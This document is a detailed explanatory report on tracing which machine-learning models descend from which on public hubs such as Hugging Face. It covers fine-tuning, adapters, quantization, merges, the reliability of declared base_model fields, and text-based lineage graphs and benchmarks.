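# Mapping model genealogy at the scale of public model hubs

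## Model hubs and how one model descends from another

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload a trained machine-learning model and anyone else can download it. Hugging Face runs the largest one. A download consists mostly of weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, stored in ordinary files. Users can copy the weights, train them further, compress them or blend them with another model's weights, and then upload the result under a new name. Model genealogy means finding out which model came from which, which is difficult because many uploaders do not name their source.

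On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models. According to Hugging Face's summer report, cited by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million at the start of 2026 to 2.96 million seven months later, or by about 2,500 a day. Most are rarely used. Of all the repositories, 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads ever, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

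A single family can be very large. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's figure of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's language models, with 180 to 210 more added each day. The number had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Hugging Face presumably counts only the models that uploaders declare as derived from Qwen, in which case the real family is larger.

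### What a repository holds

Each model has its own repository, a folder with a history of changes. The weight files take up nearly all the space. They usually use the safetensors format, which starts with a short index of the name, shape and position of every block of numbers in the file. A small text file, config.json, describes the model's design, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The tokenizer files hold the vocabulary itself, which the software uses to split text into the units that the model processes. A README file serves as the model card, where the uploader can describe the model in prose.

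The card can also include a field called base_model, where the uploader declares the model's parent. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the field takes one model or a list of models. The site then infers one of four relations to the parent (fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy or merge) unless the uploader sets the relation by hand. Hugging Face does not verify the declared parent.

Every repository also has a creation date, but these dates are only partly reliable for putting models in order. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) note in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, that the site began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date. Even a correct date shows when someone created the repository, which may be long after they trained the model.

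### Ways of making one model from another

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, adjusting the weights a little after each batch. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. If W is one of the parent's weight matrices, the child has W + Δ in its place, and Δ is usually small because the second round of training is much shorter than the first. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that tests descent from weights, partly by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for two unrelated lists. Two fine-tunes of the same base, at least of the kind that people go on to merge, have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more.

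To make an adapter, the developer freezes the parent, including W, and trains a small set of extra weights that the software adds when the model runs. In LoRA, the most common kind, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, so the working model has W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while B and A of width 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% of the original. According to the course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), such an upload usually contains the adapter weights and a file called adapter_config.json. The parent's weights are not in the repository. A developer can also compute W + BA once and publish the full result. The course notes call this a "merged model", which is confusing because it has a single parent and, for genealogy, is an ordinary fine-tune.

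Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that only about half of the models built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, were adapters, while those built on the newer Flux were overwhelmingly adapters.

Quantization rounds a model's weights to coarser values, without any further training. A weight normally takes 16 bits, and a quantized copy might use four or five, so that the model fits on a laptop. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a roughly four-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a language model with seven billion weights. The copy took up 4.4 GB, compared with about 15 GB ordinarily for such a model. Its sampled weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original's and 0.003 with those of an unrelated model of the same shape. To get that result, they first had to undo a reordering, because the program that converts files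 to GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, shuffles rows in some matrices of Llama-type models.

Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository, so one release can easily become several entries on the hub. Third parties publish many of these entries. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune builds, was the third-largest source of derivatives, according to the summer report that Constellation Research quotes.

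Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, again without training. The simplest merge is an average, taken weight by weight, which requires parents of the same shape and in practice works with parents that share a base. Another method, task arithmetic, starts from that base B and adds a portion of what each fine-tune changed:

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.3, the result is 50% of the first fine-tune, 30% of the second and 20% of the base, so it has three parents. If λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1, the base cancels out and only the two fine-tunes remain as parents. More elaborate methods discard some of the changes, or resolve sign conflicts between them, before adding them. Bin Adil and Aamir show that the mainstream methods still come close to a weighted sum within each matrix. An exception is the "frankenmerge", which stacks whole layers from different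 parents into a deeper model.

Pruning removes weights that matter little to the output. Developers may set individual weights to zero, which keeps the matrices the same shape, or remove whole neurons or layers, which changes the shape. The remaining weights are identical to the parent's until developers train the pruned model further, as they often do to recover lost performance.

A plain re-upload changes only the repository's name. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in June 2024 a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Someone can also make a copy whose weight matrices look different by reordering the neurons in a hidden layer and reordering the next layer's inputs to match, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Horwitz and colleagues count this symmetry among the main obstacles to learning from weights. Hugging Face's four relation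 types have no label for a re-upload or a pruned model.

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a teacher model, collects its answers, and trains a student model to reproduce them. The student starts from random weights or those of a third model, and each training step adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's. This doesn't use the teacher's weights, which the developer may never have had access to. Very different weights can produce similar outputs, so matching the teacher's outputs doesn't push the student's weights toward the teacher's, and the two models may have different numbers of layers. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore treat distillation as undetectable by any comparison of weights. If a developer trains a Qwen model on a closed commercial model's answers, the result still descends from Qwen by weights and inherits only behavior from the closed model.

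### The lineage graph

A lineage graph has a dot (a node) for each model and an arrow from each parent to each model made from its weights. Horwitz and colleagues define a node more exactly as a model at one point in its training, so a repository whose owner replaces the weights twice has three nodes. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node, because a model must exist before anyone can alter it. Mathematicians call this a directed acyclic graph.

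Without merges, the graph linking models to their parents would be a tree, or a set of trees, because no model would have more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues give the example of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, whose declared family has 147 members over five generations. The original model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

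A merged model has an arrow from each of its parents, so a graph that includes merges is not a tree. A set of trees always has fewer arrows than models, because every model except the roots has exactly one incoming arrow. The part of Hugging Face that Horwitz and colleagues plotted has about 63,000 models in 28 separate clusters. If each cluster were a tree, there would be about 62,970 arrows, but they counted more than 65,000. The surplus of about 2,000 can only come from models with several parents.

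Six imaginary models are enough to show all this. Each has billions of weights, of which the table gives four.

| Model | How its maker produced it | Four of its weights | Entry in base_model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | trained from scratch (the root) | 0.50, −1.20, 0.80, 0.30 | none needed |
| B | fine-tune of A | 0.53, −1.18, 0.80, 0.26 | A |
| C | fine-tune of A | 0.52, −1.23, 0.85, 0.30 | A |
| D | quantized copy of B, rounded to steps of 0.05 | 0.55, −1.20, 0.80, 0.25 | B |
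| E | merge, half B and half C | 0.525, −1.205, 0.825, 0.28 | B and C |
| F | re-upload of C under a new name | 0.52, −1.23, 0.85, 0.30 | left empty |

The arrows run from A to B and C, from B to D and E, and from C to E and F. A tree of six models would have five arrows, but this graph has six because E has two parents, B and C, both fine-tuned from A. On these four weights, E is about 0.041 from each of A, B and C, so distance alone cannot identify its parents. The numbers were chosen to make the tie exact, but real merges come close to it because, as Bin Adil and Aamir observe, separate fine-tuning runs tend to change the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

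### Four claims about descent

Claims about where a model came from can mean different things. The weakest is that two models are related, meaning that they share an ancestor or one descends from the other. D and F are related in this sense because both descend from A, though their makers may not have known of each other's work. Relatedness is symmetric, so this claim doesn't specify who took what from whom.

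Ancestry between models runs in only one direction, as from A to D. Similarity alone does not establish that direction. C and F have identical weights, so only information outside the weights, such as the upload dates, could indicate which is the copy.

Parenthood is narrower still. B is D's parent but A is not, so identifying D's parent means ruling out A, C and every other close relative. The parent may also be unavailable for comparison. If B's maker deletes B, D still descends from it, but the nearest ancestor left on the hub is A.

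Determining whether the uploader declared the descent requires checking the repository's text as well as its weights. F is an undeclared derivative because its uploader left the field empty, and it would still be one if the uploader had entered an unrelated model. If D's uploader had entered A, the entry would be partly right, because A is an ancestor of D but not its parent. An empty field alone doesn't show whether a model is a derivative, since A's field is also empty and A has no parent.

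Which of these claims matters depends on the purpose. A company that licenses its model on conditions wants to find descendants whose uploaders do not acknowledge it. Laufer and colleagues found that licenses tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes departing from the parent's terms, though whether a particular case is a breach is a legal question. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis linking Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied that it had derived one from the other. A security team that discovers a hidden flaw in A needs a list of all its descendants, B to F, because any of them may have inherited the flaw, but the exact parent of each hardly matters. Researchers often need the exact parent-child links. Horwitz and colleagues used them to compare how different fields build on earlier models. They also used them to estimate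 test scores in a family of 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B, only 300 of which had a published score on the test, by averaging the scores of each model's nearest neighbors in the graph.

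## How often the declared parent is given, and how often it is right

Most maps of Hugging Face start from the base_model field, because it is the only place where uploaders name a model's parent in a form that a program can collect for millions of models. These maps miss a link when a model has a parent but the field is empty, and they contain an error when the uploader has entered an earlier ancestor or a model that is not an ancestor. Researchers have counted empty fields several times, but they have estimated only once, and roughly, how often uploaders name an earlier ancestor. The large studies of the hub do not measure how often the declared parent is false.

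### Who fills in the field

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for people who publish models, an uploader can fill in the field with a form on the model's page, by editing the README file directly, or by having a Python program write the entry. All three produce a line of text such as "base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta", with the owner's username before the slash and the model's name after it.

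Many libraries also write metadata into the card when they upload a model, so an uploader may declare a parent without thinking about it. Laufer and colleagues found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in about 30% of derivative models' cards. The phrase appeared only in fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that it comes from the libraries developers use for training. Automatic entries should be more reliable than typed ones, since the library can record the name the developer used to load the parent. But if the developer loads the parent from a local folder, the library gets only the folder's name. Merged models have the most complicated ancestry, but their parents are often recorded. Horwitz and colleagues note that developers make many merges with a few popular libraries, which usually list the parents in the card.

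An uploader can state the relation to the parent in an optional field, base_model_relation. Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, which used data from July 2024, found no standard way to record whether a child was a fine-tune or a quantized copy. Hugging Face's guide does not explain how the site infers the relation when this newer field is empty. While reviewing model cards for their atlas of models, Horwitz and colleagues found some models wrongly labeled "quantized" and some quantized models without the label. They recommend identifying quantized models by the number format in the weight files.

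Hugging Face promises that a task label, such as text generation, will be valid if the uploader sets it in the form, but makes no similar promise for base_model. Stalnaker found 310 models whose owners had entered the same parent more than once, in one case 64 times, and took this as a sign that Hugging Face did not validate the field. Repeated entries are mostly harmless, but a program that counts entries could mistake an ordinary fine-tune for a merge.

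Stalnaker explains why such mistakes survive by comparing models with ordinary software. An installer works from a list of the packages a program needs, so a mistake in the list soon causes a failure that someone has to fix. A model runs just as well with the wrong parent on its card, so the mistake can stay there for years. Adapters are a partial exception, because an adapter can't run without its base. Its configuration file therefore normally contains the base's name, whatever the uploader puts on the card.

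Hugging Face has used those configuration files to fill some of the gaps. Its machine learning librarian runs *Librarian Bots*, a project to improve the hub's documentation, partly through automation. For example, the project's automated account, Librarian Bot, found the name open_llama_7b in the configuration file of an adapter called quotes_test and proposed adding it to the card as the parent. The repository's owner decides whether to accept such a proposal. A change history on Hugging Face (2023) shows that one was accepted on 21 December of that year. Staff have also made proposals by hand. In 2024, an employee with the username davanstrien suggested adding a missing parent, and the uploader thanked them and accepted the change.

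Hugging Face also recruited volunteers through its *Base Model Metadata Sprint*, which offered prizes for strong contributions and supplied a spreadsheet of models with no declared parent. Each volunteer picked a model, preferably one with many likes, and checked that nobody else had recently proposed a parent for it. They then searched the card and the rest of the repository for mentions of an earlier model, proposed a parent to the model's owner, with reasons, and marked the row as done. The organizers asked volunteers to name the most direct ancestor and to leave the field empty rather than add something incorrect.

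Judging by its file name, the spreadsheet covered only models that already had a README and a chat template, which is text that formats conversations for a language model. That excludes most image and audio models. It also excludes every model without a README, for which a volunteer would have had little to read.

### Models with no declared parent

The most precise count comes from a license audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), which collected the metadata of all models on Hugging Face as of 8 August 2025. Only 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models (29.6%) had a base_model tag, and even fewer (7.1%) named their training data.

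Other counts are similar. Horwitz and colleagues reported in their 2025 atlas paper that fewer than 30% of models specified a parent. Stalnaker's data, about a year older than the audit, contained 274,104 parent-child links among 760,460 models. Since a merge accounts for several links, at most 36% of those models had a recorded parent.

The 1,353,889 models without a tag, 70% of those in the audit, include nearly all the models that have no parent, so they are not all undeclared derivatives. Stalnaker found more than 5,600 models named ppo-LunarLander-v2, after a beginner's exercise in which a small program learns to land a simulated spacecraft. People normally train such a model from scratch. An empty field is correct for a model trained this way, as it is for the big base models at the top of each family. The organizers of the volunteer sprint to find missing parents also told participants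 that some models have no clear base.

Other untagged models do have a parent, and their uploaders may have disclosed it in the text of the model card or in the repository name. A program that reads only the tag will miss these disclosures.

The tags are not enough to calculate what share of derivatives have a declared parent, because they do not show how many derivatives there are in total. The share would be 29.6% if every untagged model in the audit were a derivative, about 46% if half were, and 100% if none were.

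The gaps are probably not spread evenly across the hub. Laufer and colleagues found that missing cards are far more common among models with no known relatives. This is partly because the tag comes mainly from the card, so a model without a card can usually join a family only if someone else names it as a parent. Stalnaker looked at complete chains of declared descent, from a root to a model with no children, and found that in 82.9% of them the owner of the last model owned none of the others. People may mostly build on other people's models, but Stalnaker also suggests that they may skip the field when they build on their own. If so, a map based on declarations would underrepresent work that a developer does in several steps.

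Well-known models don't necessarily have better cards. OpenAI's clip-vit-large-patch14-336, an image model, had 5.8 million downloads in Stalnaker's data, but its card contained little more than some training settings and software versions.

### The figure of 60%

People often claim that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face are undocumented. The figure seems to come from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), which reported that over 60% of models lacked information about their heritage. According to its appendix, about 290,000 of more than 800,000 models, or 36%, had no card. The paper used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to read the other 510,000 or so cards, and about 35% of these contained nothing useful about any earlier model. Together the two groups make up roughly 470,000 models, or 59%, so "over 60%" is slightly too high even for the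 share of models lacking heritage information.

The number then took on other meanings. In the 2025 atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues use "over 60%" for models that have no card at all, although elsewhere in the same paper they put that share at "over 50%". In an appendix, they use it for the part of the graph that is unknown, mainly because uploaders do not name the parent. Side by side, the available counts look like this:

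| Quantity | Share of models | Source | Year of the data or paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model card | 36% | Horwitz and colleagues, heritage paper | 2024 |
| No model card | 33% | Laufer and colleagues | 2025 |
| No card, or a card with nothing useful about an earlier model | 59% | Horwitz and colleagues, heritage paper | 2024 |
| Neither a declared parent nor a declared child | about 69% | Horwitz and colleagues, atlas paper | 2025 |
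| No base_model tag | 70.4% | Jewitt and colleagues | 2025 |

The two counts of missing cards agree fairly well. Laufer and colleagues retrieved 1,247,149 cards for 1.86 million models, or 67%, which leaves a third without one. Cards that users can see only after accepting an owner's terms do not explain the higher figures, because Stalnaker found that fewer than 1% of cards were unavailable through the site's API. So 60% is far too high for missing cards and about ten points too low for missing parents. It is roughly right only for what the 2024 paper counted, which was models whose cards are either missing or useless for genealogy.

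A card's existence doesn't prove much. The shortest one Laufer and colleagues found had 11 characters, and a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's.

### An ancestor in place of the parent

Uploaders can name an earlier ancestor by accident. The root is usually the most famous model in a family, so someone who has fine-tuned an obscure variant of Llama may think of the result as a Llama fine-tune. Copying a model card can have the same effect. In the six-model example, C is a fine-tune of A, and F is a re-upload of C. If F's uploader had copied C's card along with the weights, F's declared parent would have been A instead of C. Horwitz and colleagues report that public hubs contain many duplicates.

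Only Horwitz and colleagues (2024) have tried to measure how often model cards name the actual parent. After they set aside the missing and useless cards, about 330,000 models remained. They read 500 randomly chosen cards by hand and saw that uploaders had often named only the root. They estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 cards identified the actual parent, which is at most about 165,000 models, or a fifth of all those they started with.

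With 500 cards, the margin of sampling error is only about four percentage points. A more serious problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they had no independent record of the true parents. They had to judge from each card whether the model it named was the parent or a more distant ancestor. They also assessed the whole card, including its prose, so their estimate does not apply directly to the base_model field. The estimate describes the hub in 2024, when the hub had about a third as many models as it has now. The later counts by Laufer and colleagues and Jewitt and colleagues do not separate parents from earlier ancestors.

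If uploaders still often name the root instead of the fine-tune they started from, maps based on declarations make families look flatter than they are. In a set of more than 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of image models were one step from the root, compared with 55% of language models. They concluded that developers of image models tend to move on to new base models, while developers of language models refine existing ones repeatedly. That may well be true, but the same pattern would appear if uploaders of image models were more likely to name the root carelessly, since each such declaration places a model one step from the root.

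Some owners do record every step. The longest chain in Stalnaker's data has 40 models. It starts with Cohere's language model Command R and continues through 39 models from a single account, named command-r-39-layer down to command-r-1-layer. If the owner had entered Command R as the parent each time, all 39 would look like siblings.

When an uploader lists an earlier ancestor as the parent, the effect on a search depends on where in the chain the trait of interest arose. Suppose B's maker introduces a security flaw while fine-tuning A, and D, a quantized copy of B, inherits it. If D's uploader lists A as the parent, a search for B's declared descendants will miss D. If the flaw had already been in A, a search for A's declared descendants would still find D.

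### False parents

Some false entries can be spotted without examining the weights, because a model can't be its own ancestor. Stalnaker found 684 loops in the declared relations, compared with 274,104 parent-child links, or about a quarter of one percent. In 675 of the loops, the owner had entered the model as its own parent. Some of these entries may be accurate in a sense, since a developer who trains a model further and overwrites the old weights has made it from an earlier version of the same repository. The other nine loops pass through at least one other entry, so one of the declarations in each is almost certainly wrong.

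Horwitz and colleagues compared upload dates for more than 400,000 declared relations and found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73%. In at least 1,000 relations, the child seems to have come first. Some of these probably have innocent explanations, such as the parent's owner uploading it late or recreating its repository. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the declared parent is right, because the popular base models are old and almost any new upload could name one of them and pass.

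A program that builds the map can also introduce a false parent. Stalnaker found 16,477 cases in which developers had entered a parent's name without its owner, such as "roberta-base" for Facebook's language model. There were 39 other models called roberta-base, all from different owners. Most developers who enter the short name presumably mean Facebook's model, and a program will usually link to that one. If a developer meant one of the others, the link is wrong.

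None of these checks would catch an uploader who hid a model's origin by declaring a real, older model of the same design as its parent. Detecting the false declaration would require comparing the child's weights with those of the declared parent, and none of the large studies of the hub does this for a broad sample of declarations.

Declared parents have been compared with reconstructed ones on a small scale, but to test the reconstruction method rather than the declarations. In a 2024 paper, Horwitz and colleagues reconstructed the family tree of five early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion from their weights. The reconstruction matched three of the four links described in the model cards. It placed version 1.4 below version 1.3, while the cards describe the two as siblings. The researchers trusted the cards and counted the difference as their method's mistake, which is reasonable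 for a model whose makers documented it in detail. For the atlas, Horwitz and colleagues again took the declared parents as the truth, but in three large families full of uploads by strangers. That design counts every false declaration against the method and doesn't show how many declarations were false.

An audit could check a random sample of declared links instead of the whole hub. If auditors checked 1,000 links and found no false parent, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of declared links name a false parent. They would have to download up to 2,000 models and inspect each apparent mismatch by hand, because weight comparisons are sometimes wrong. They would also have to decide how to treat declared parents that no longer exist.

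### Parents that have disappeared

An accurate declaration can stop working later. Uploaders refer to a parent by its owner and name, and either can change. Every model on Hugging Face also has a permanent identifier, but Stalnaker found no uploader who had used one to declare a parent. In the July 2024 data, 596 models had been renamed. The site redirects the old name to the new one, so a program can usually follow the reference, but it is unclear how long the redirects last or what happens if someone else takes the old name.

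Redirects do not help in every case. Stalnaker could not match 2,501 declarations, involving up to 1,371 different parents, to any known model. Owners may have deleted some of these parents, made them private or renamed them in a way that left no trace. Others may never have been on Hugging Face, and some entries are probably typos.

Horwitz and colleagues counted deletions separately and found that 1,612 of the 33,870 source models they identified (4.8%) were gone. One of them was runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5, whose removal broke 3,038 references. A program that drops every link to a missing model would leave those children without a parent, and the map would no longer show that they share an origin. Horwitz and colleagues avoided this by manually restoring the model and its links in their graph.

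Comparing a child with its declared parent requires the parent's weights, which restoring its name in a graph does not recover. A surviving copy elsewhere would be enough. If there is none, Horwitz and colleagues point to a method for recovering a lost model from several of its LoRA fine-tunes. If their makers published the full weights, each fine-tune has the form W + BA, where W is the same for all of them and BA differs. With enough fine-tunes, it is possible to work out W.

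## Lineage inferred from text and configuration files

A program can map part of a hub's genealogy without opening any weight files, because uploaders and their software often name the parent model in the text published with the weights. This text is easy to collect because it is small. Laufer and colleagues needed about 10 GB for 1.86 million models with their cards, which is less than the weights of one ordinary seven-billion-parameter language model, and about 500 MB without the cards.

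### From metadata to a graph

Hugging Face's API returns metadata for up to 1,000 models per request, so Laufer and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 requests to cover the whole hub. Collecting the model cards took much longer because each card needs its own request.

The next step is to look for a parent in the tags, the short labels the site keeps for each model. If the uploader has declared a parent, one tag contains the relation and the parent's name, in the form "base_model:finetune:" followed by the name. When this tag was missing, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, searched three other fields: the base recorded in an adapter's configuration and two versions of the card's base_model entry. Because they used these fields only as a fallback, they rarely had to choose between conflicting values. But they could also miss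 adapters whose tag and configuration name different parents, a conflict that is worth investigating.

Configuration files can also contain clues to a model's parent. The _name_or_path entry in config.json often records where the developer's software loaded the starting model from. For a chatbot called rockchatbot, the entry is microsoft/DialoGPT-small. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, collected these entries for 317,133 language models and used the card's base_model field where the entry was missing or incomplete. They found some text for 93.5% of the models, but much of it was useless for genealogy, such as the temporary folder /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x. After they kept only the names that matched a model in their own data, 150,951 parent-child pairs remained, enough to identify a parent for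 at most 48% of the models.

The same entry can reveal an undeclared derivative. If the uploader of F, the unlabeled re-upload in the six-model example, copied C's config.json along with the weights, the file may contain A's name. A program would then correctly place F among A's descendants, but not directly below C.

Model cards are harder to use because they are written in prose. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) used software to find names and phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" in the text. It also collected links from the pages where Hugging Face lists a model's known derivatives. Ajibode and colleagues chose not to use the prose because many cards mention unrelated models for comparison. *ModelTables* (Dong, Zhong and Miller, 2025) had to exclude a link to a research paper that is part of Hugging Face's card template and that many uploaders forget to delete. To collect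 tables about models, it counted a model as related to any other model that its card links to. This is reasonable for a search tool but far too loose for a family tree, since a card may link to a competitor.

Once the program has a name, it has to match it to a repository, which may have a new name or no longer exist. Rahman and colleagues compared daily lists of the hub between 25 June and 15 July 2025 and found that users added about 3,843 models a day and deleted about 779. At that rate, users would delete some 280,000 models a year, although many of those may be short-lived test uploads. To keep their map current, they fetch metadata only for the models that have changed and combine it with the old graph:

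G(t+1) = G(t) ∪ Δ(t+1)

Here G(t) is the graph on day t and Δ(t+1) is the set of changes on day t+1. Taken literally, this rule never removes a model, which suits genealogy.

Finally, the program removes duplicates and models listed as their own parents, and draws the arrows. Mistakes at this stage can be hard to notice. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) found that three of the four relation files in HuggingBench, a public set of tests built from Hugging Face data, numbered the models differently from the main list. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, for example, was number 17166 in the main list and 366541 in one of the relation files. Matching by number would have given it the relations of an unrelated web app. Each file passed the usual checks for missing and out-of-range numbers, and Podstawski found the error only by matching the entries by name.

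### How much the largest maps connect

The three largest studies cover nearly the same hub at different times, but they count different things.

| Map | Date of data | Models examined | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million | 1.86 million, linked or not | 191,072 from parents to fine-tunes, leaving out other relations |
| Rahman and colleagues | June 2025 | 1.8 million | 334,020 models and 68,634 datasets | 462,524, including links to datasets |
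| Wei and colleagues | February 2026 | 2.56 million | 685,139 | 682,785 |

Most models remain unconnected. The graph by Wei and colleagues leaves out at least 1.87 million, or 73%, of the models they examined. HuggingGraph, the map by Rahman and colleagues, leaves out about 1.47 million, or 81%. Better programs could connect some of these models, but Rahman and colleagues found that about 550,000 had no metadata beyond a name and nearly 400,000 more were empty. These made up about half the hub at the time, and a text-based method could use only the hints in their names.

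Searching several fields seems to have added little coverage. Wei and colleagues found a usable link for 750,495 models, or 29.4%, almost the same share as had a base_model tag six months earlier. They then lost at least 65,000 models in cleaning, partly because they dropped links with a known parent but no clear relation type. That made sense for their purpose of measuring which models attract later development, but for a genealogy it would be better to keep such links and mark the relation as unknown.

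About 44% of the models in this graph belong to a single cluster, which includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. None of these descends from another, so models with several parents must have joined their families. The graph records Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, as a merge of an image model from Google and a language model from Alibaba, although nobody averaged their weights. Eagle2.5-8B needs both components because it takes in images as well as text. Two models in the same cluster may therefore have no common ancestor. Membership in HuggingGraph's largest cluster, which contains 61% of its nodes, is even weaker evidence of common descent, because a dataset can also connect two models.

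HuggingGraph's dataset links look unreliable. The ten datasets listed as training the most models all have the names of language models, such as Mistral-v0.1 and open_llama_3b, so the program may have mistaken parent models for training data. For the top two, five of the eight counts of derived models are exactly 300, which suggests that the program stopped reading long lists after 300 entries. The links between models may have similar gaps. HuggingGraph contains 6,744 descendants of Mistral-7B-v0.1, while the atlas by Horwitz and colleagues has 17,500 models in its Mistral-7B family, although they may have defined the family more broadly.

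Rahman and colleagues also tried their method on Kaggle, a smaller hub run by Google, where they collected 2,640 of about 3,600 models. The resulting graph had 448 clusters, the largest with only 65 nodes.

The fine-tunes mapped by Laufer and colleagues form wide, shallow families, with about 120 million pairs of siblings but only 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Part of this pattern may come from uploaders who name the root model instead of the actual parent.

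### Filling in the missing labels

A graph may show that one model came from another without showing how. Ajibode and colleagues developed SemFin, which predicts the missing reuse method, such as fine-tuning or quantization. It can also predict the license and three other fields.

SemFin uses a repository's tags and the names, but not the values, of the settings in its config.json. It first removes layer numbers, so layers.0.bias and layers.1.bias both become layers.bias and models of different depths can be compared. Child models keep 98.2% of their parent's settings on average, so the few changes are informative. For example, quantized copies gain settings such as quantization_config.bits, and models adapted to classify text may gain problem_type. A classifier learns these patterns from labeled models and predicts labels for the others.

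The predictions roughly quadrupled the number of chains with known reuse methods, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper's abstract calls this a 75.9% expansion, but that figure is the share of the new total that the predictions added.

SemFin does not discover unknown parents. All the links in those chains came from _name_or_path or base_model. If D's uploader had named B as the parent without stating the relation, SemFin could label the link as quantization. If the uploader had not named B anywhere, SemFin could still predict D's reuse method and license but could not connect D to B.

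The predicted labels are also less certain than the reported accuracy suggests. To label training examples, Ajibode and colleagues searched each model's configuration, then its tags and finally its name for words such as "lora", "4bit" and "merged". This labelled 150,044 models. The classifier also uses the configuration and tags as input, so a high score partly reflects relearning the keyword rules. The keywords matched nothing in the other 167,089 models, which may differ from the training examples in ways that the test could not detect. SemFin's best result, 97.7% accuracy, was for the model type, which all 317,133 configuration files already listed.

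The selection of models also limits SemFin's reach. Ajibode and colleagues started from a list of 1,048,575 models from January 2025 and kept only language models with a task label and an accessible config.json, about 30% of the list. Only 2,276 of the models that the keyword rules labeled were adapters or similar lightweight fine-tunes, presumably because adapters usually come with adapter_config.json instead of config.json. In the graph Wei and colleagues built a year later, adapters were the largest group, with about 270,000 models. The starting list may also have been incomplete. Its length is exactly the number of rows that fit below the header in an Excel spreadsheet, and HuggingBench's crawl a month earlier had found 1.2 million models.

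### How well text identifies a parent

If no field contains the parent's name, a program could look for the model with the most similar text. Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata using a measure that gives more weight to rare terms. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than a parent and its child. Fine-tunes tend to change in the same ways, for example by dropping languages from the parent's list of supported languages. Choosing the closest match would therefore often identify a sibling rather than the parent.

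Podstawski used the same kind of measure on fuller descriptions, including text from the cards. The median similarity was 0.40 for pairs of models from the same publisher and 0.03 for random pairs. In a sample of derivatives, the median similarity between parent and child was only 0.13 to 0.22, depending on the relation. So similar text is a better sign of a shared publisher than of descent, probably because publishers reuse their own templates.

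Names in the model card are more useful. One of HuggingBench's tests hides the link between a derived model and its base, and a method must rank the possible bases. The test has 2,055 cases, 94% of them fine-tunes. The best method in the original study was TransE, which learns a vector for every model and every type of relation, so that adding the relation's vector to one model's vector comes close to the vector of the other model. It then ranks the possible bases by how well they fit.

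Podstawski compared TransE with a much simpler method that needs no training, which extracts model names from the card and ranks them in order of appearance. HuggingBench had removed the base_model field from the cards but left the prose. The right base was among the extracted names in 54.3% of cases. The card-reading method ranked it first in 54.2% of cases, compared with 44.2% for TransE. The two methods were almost equal on the benchmark's main score, mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a correct first choice, 1/2 for a correct second choice and so on. TransE scored 0.549 and the card-reading method 0.542.

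Listing the names from the card first, then TransE's ranking of all other models, raised the score to 0.831. The cards account for about 0.542 of this. The remaining 0.289 comes from the 45.7% of cases in which the card did not yield the right base. The combination works because TransE did well in those cases, with an average score of about 0.63.

A method may therefore score well on such a benchmark by reading an answer the uploader already wrote down. Podstawski recommends that future versions hide model names in the cards or report how well a simple text search does.

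Even with the names hidden, the benchmark can only include models with a recorded parent, and an uploader who declares the parent in one place is more likely to mention it in another. The 54% would probably be lower for models without a declared parent, which a genealogy most needs to place. TransE would also have trouble with them, because it learns a model's position from its links, and an undeclared derivative may have none. Like the tests Horwitz and colleagues ran for their atlas, the benchmark also counts every false declaration against the method.

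### When the configuration points to a parent

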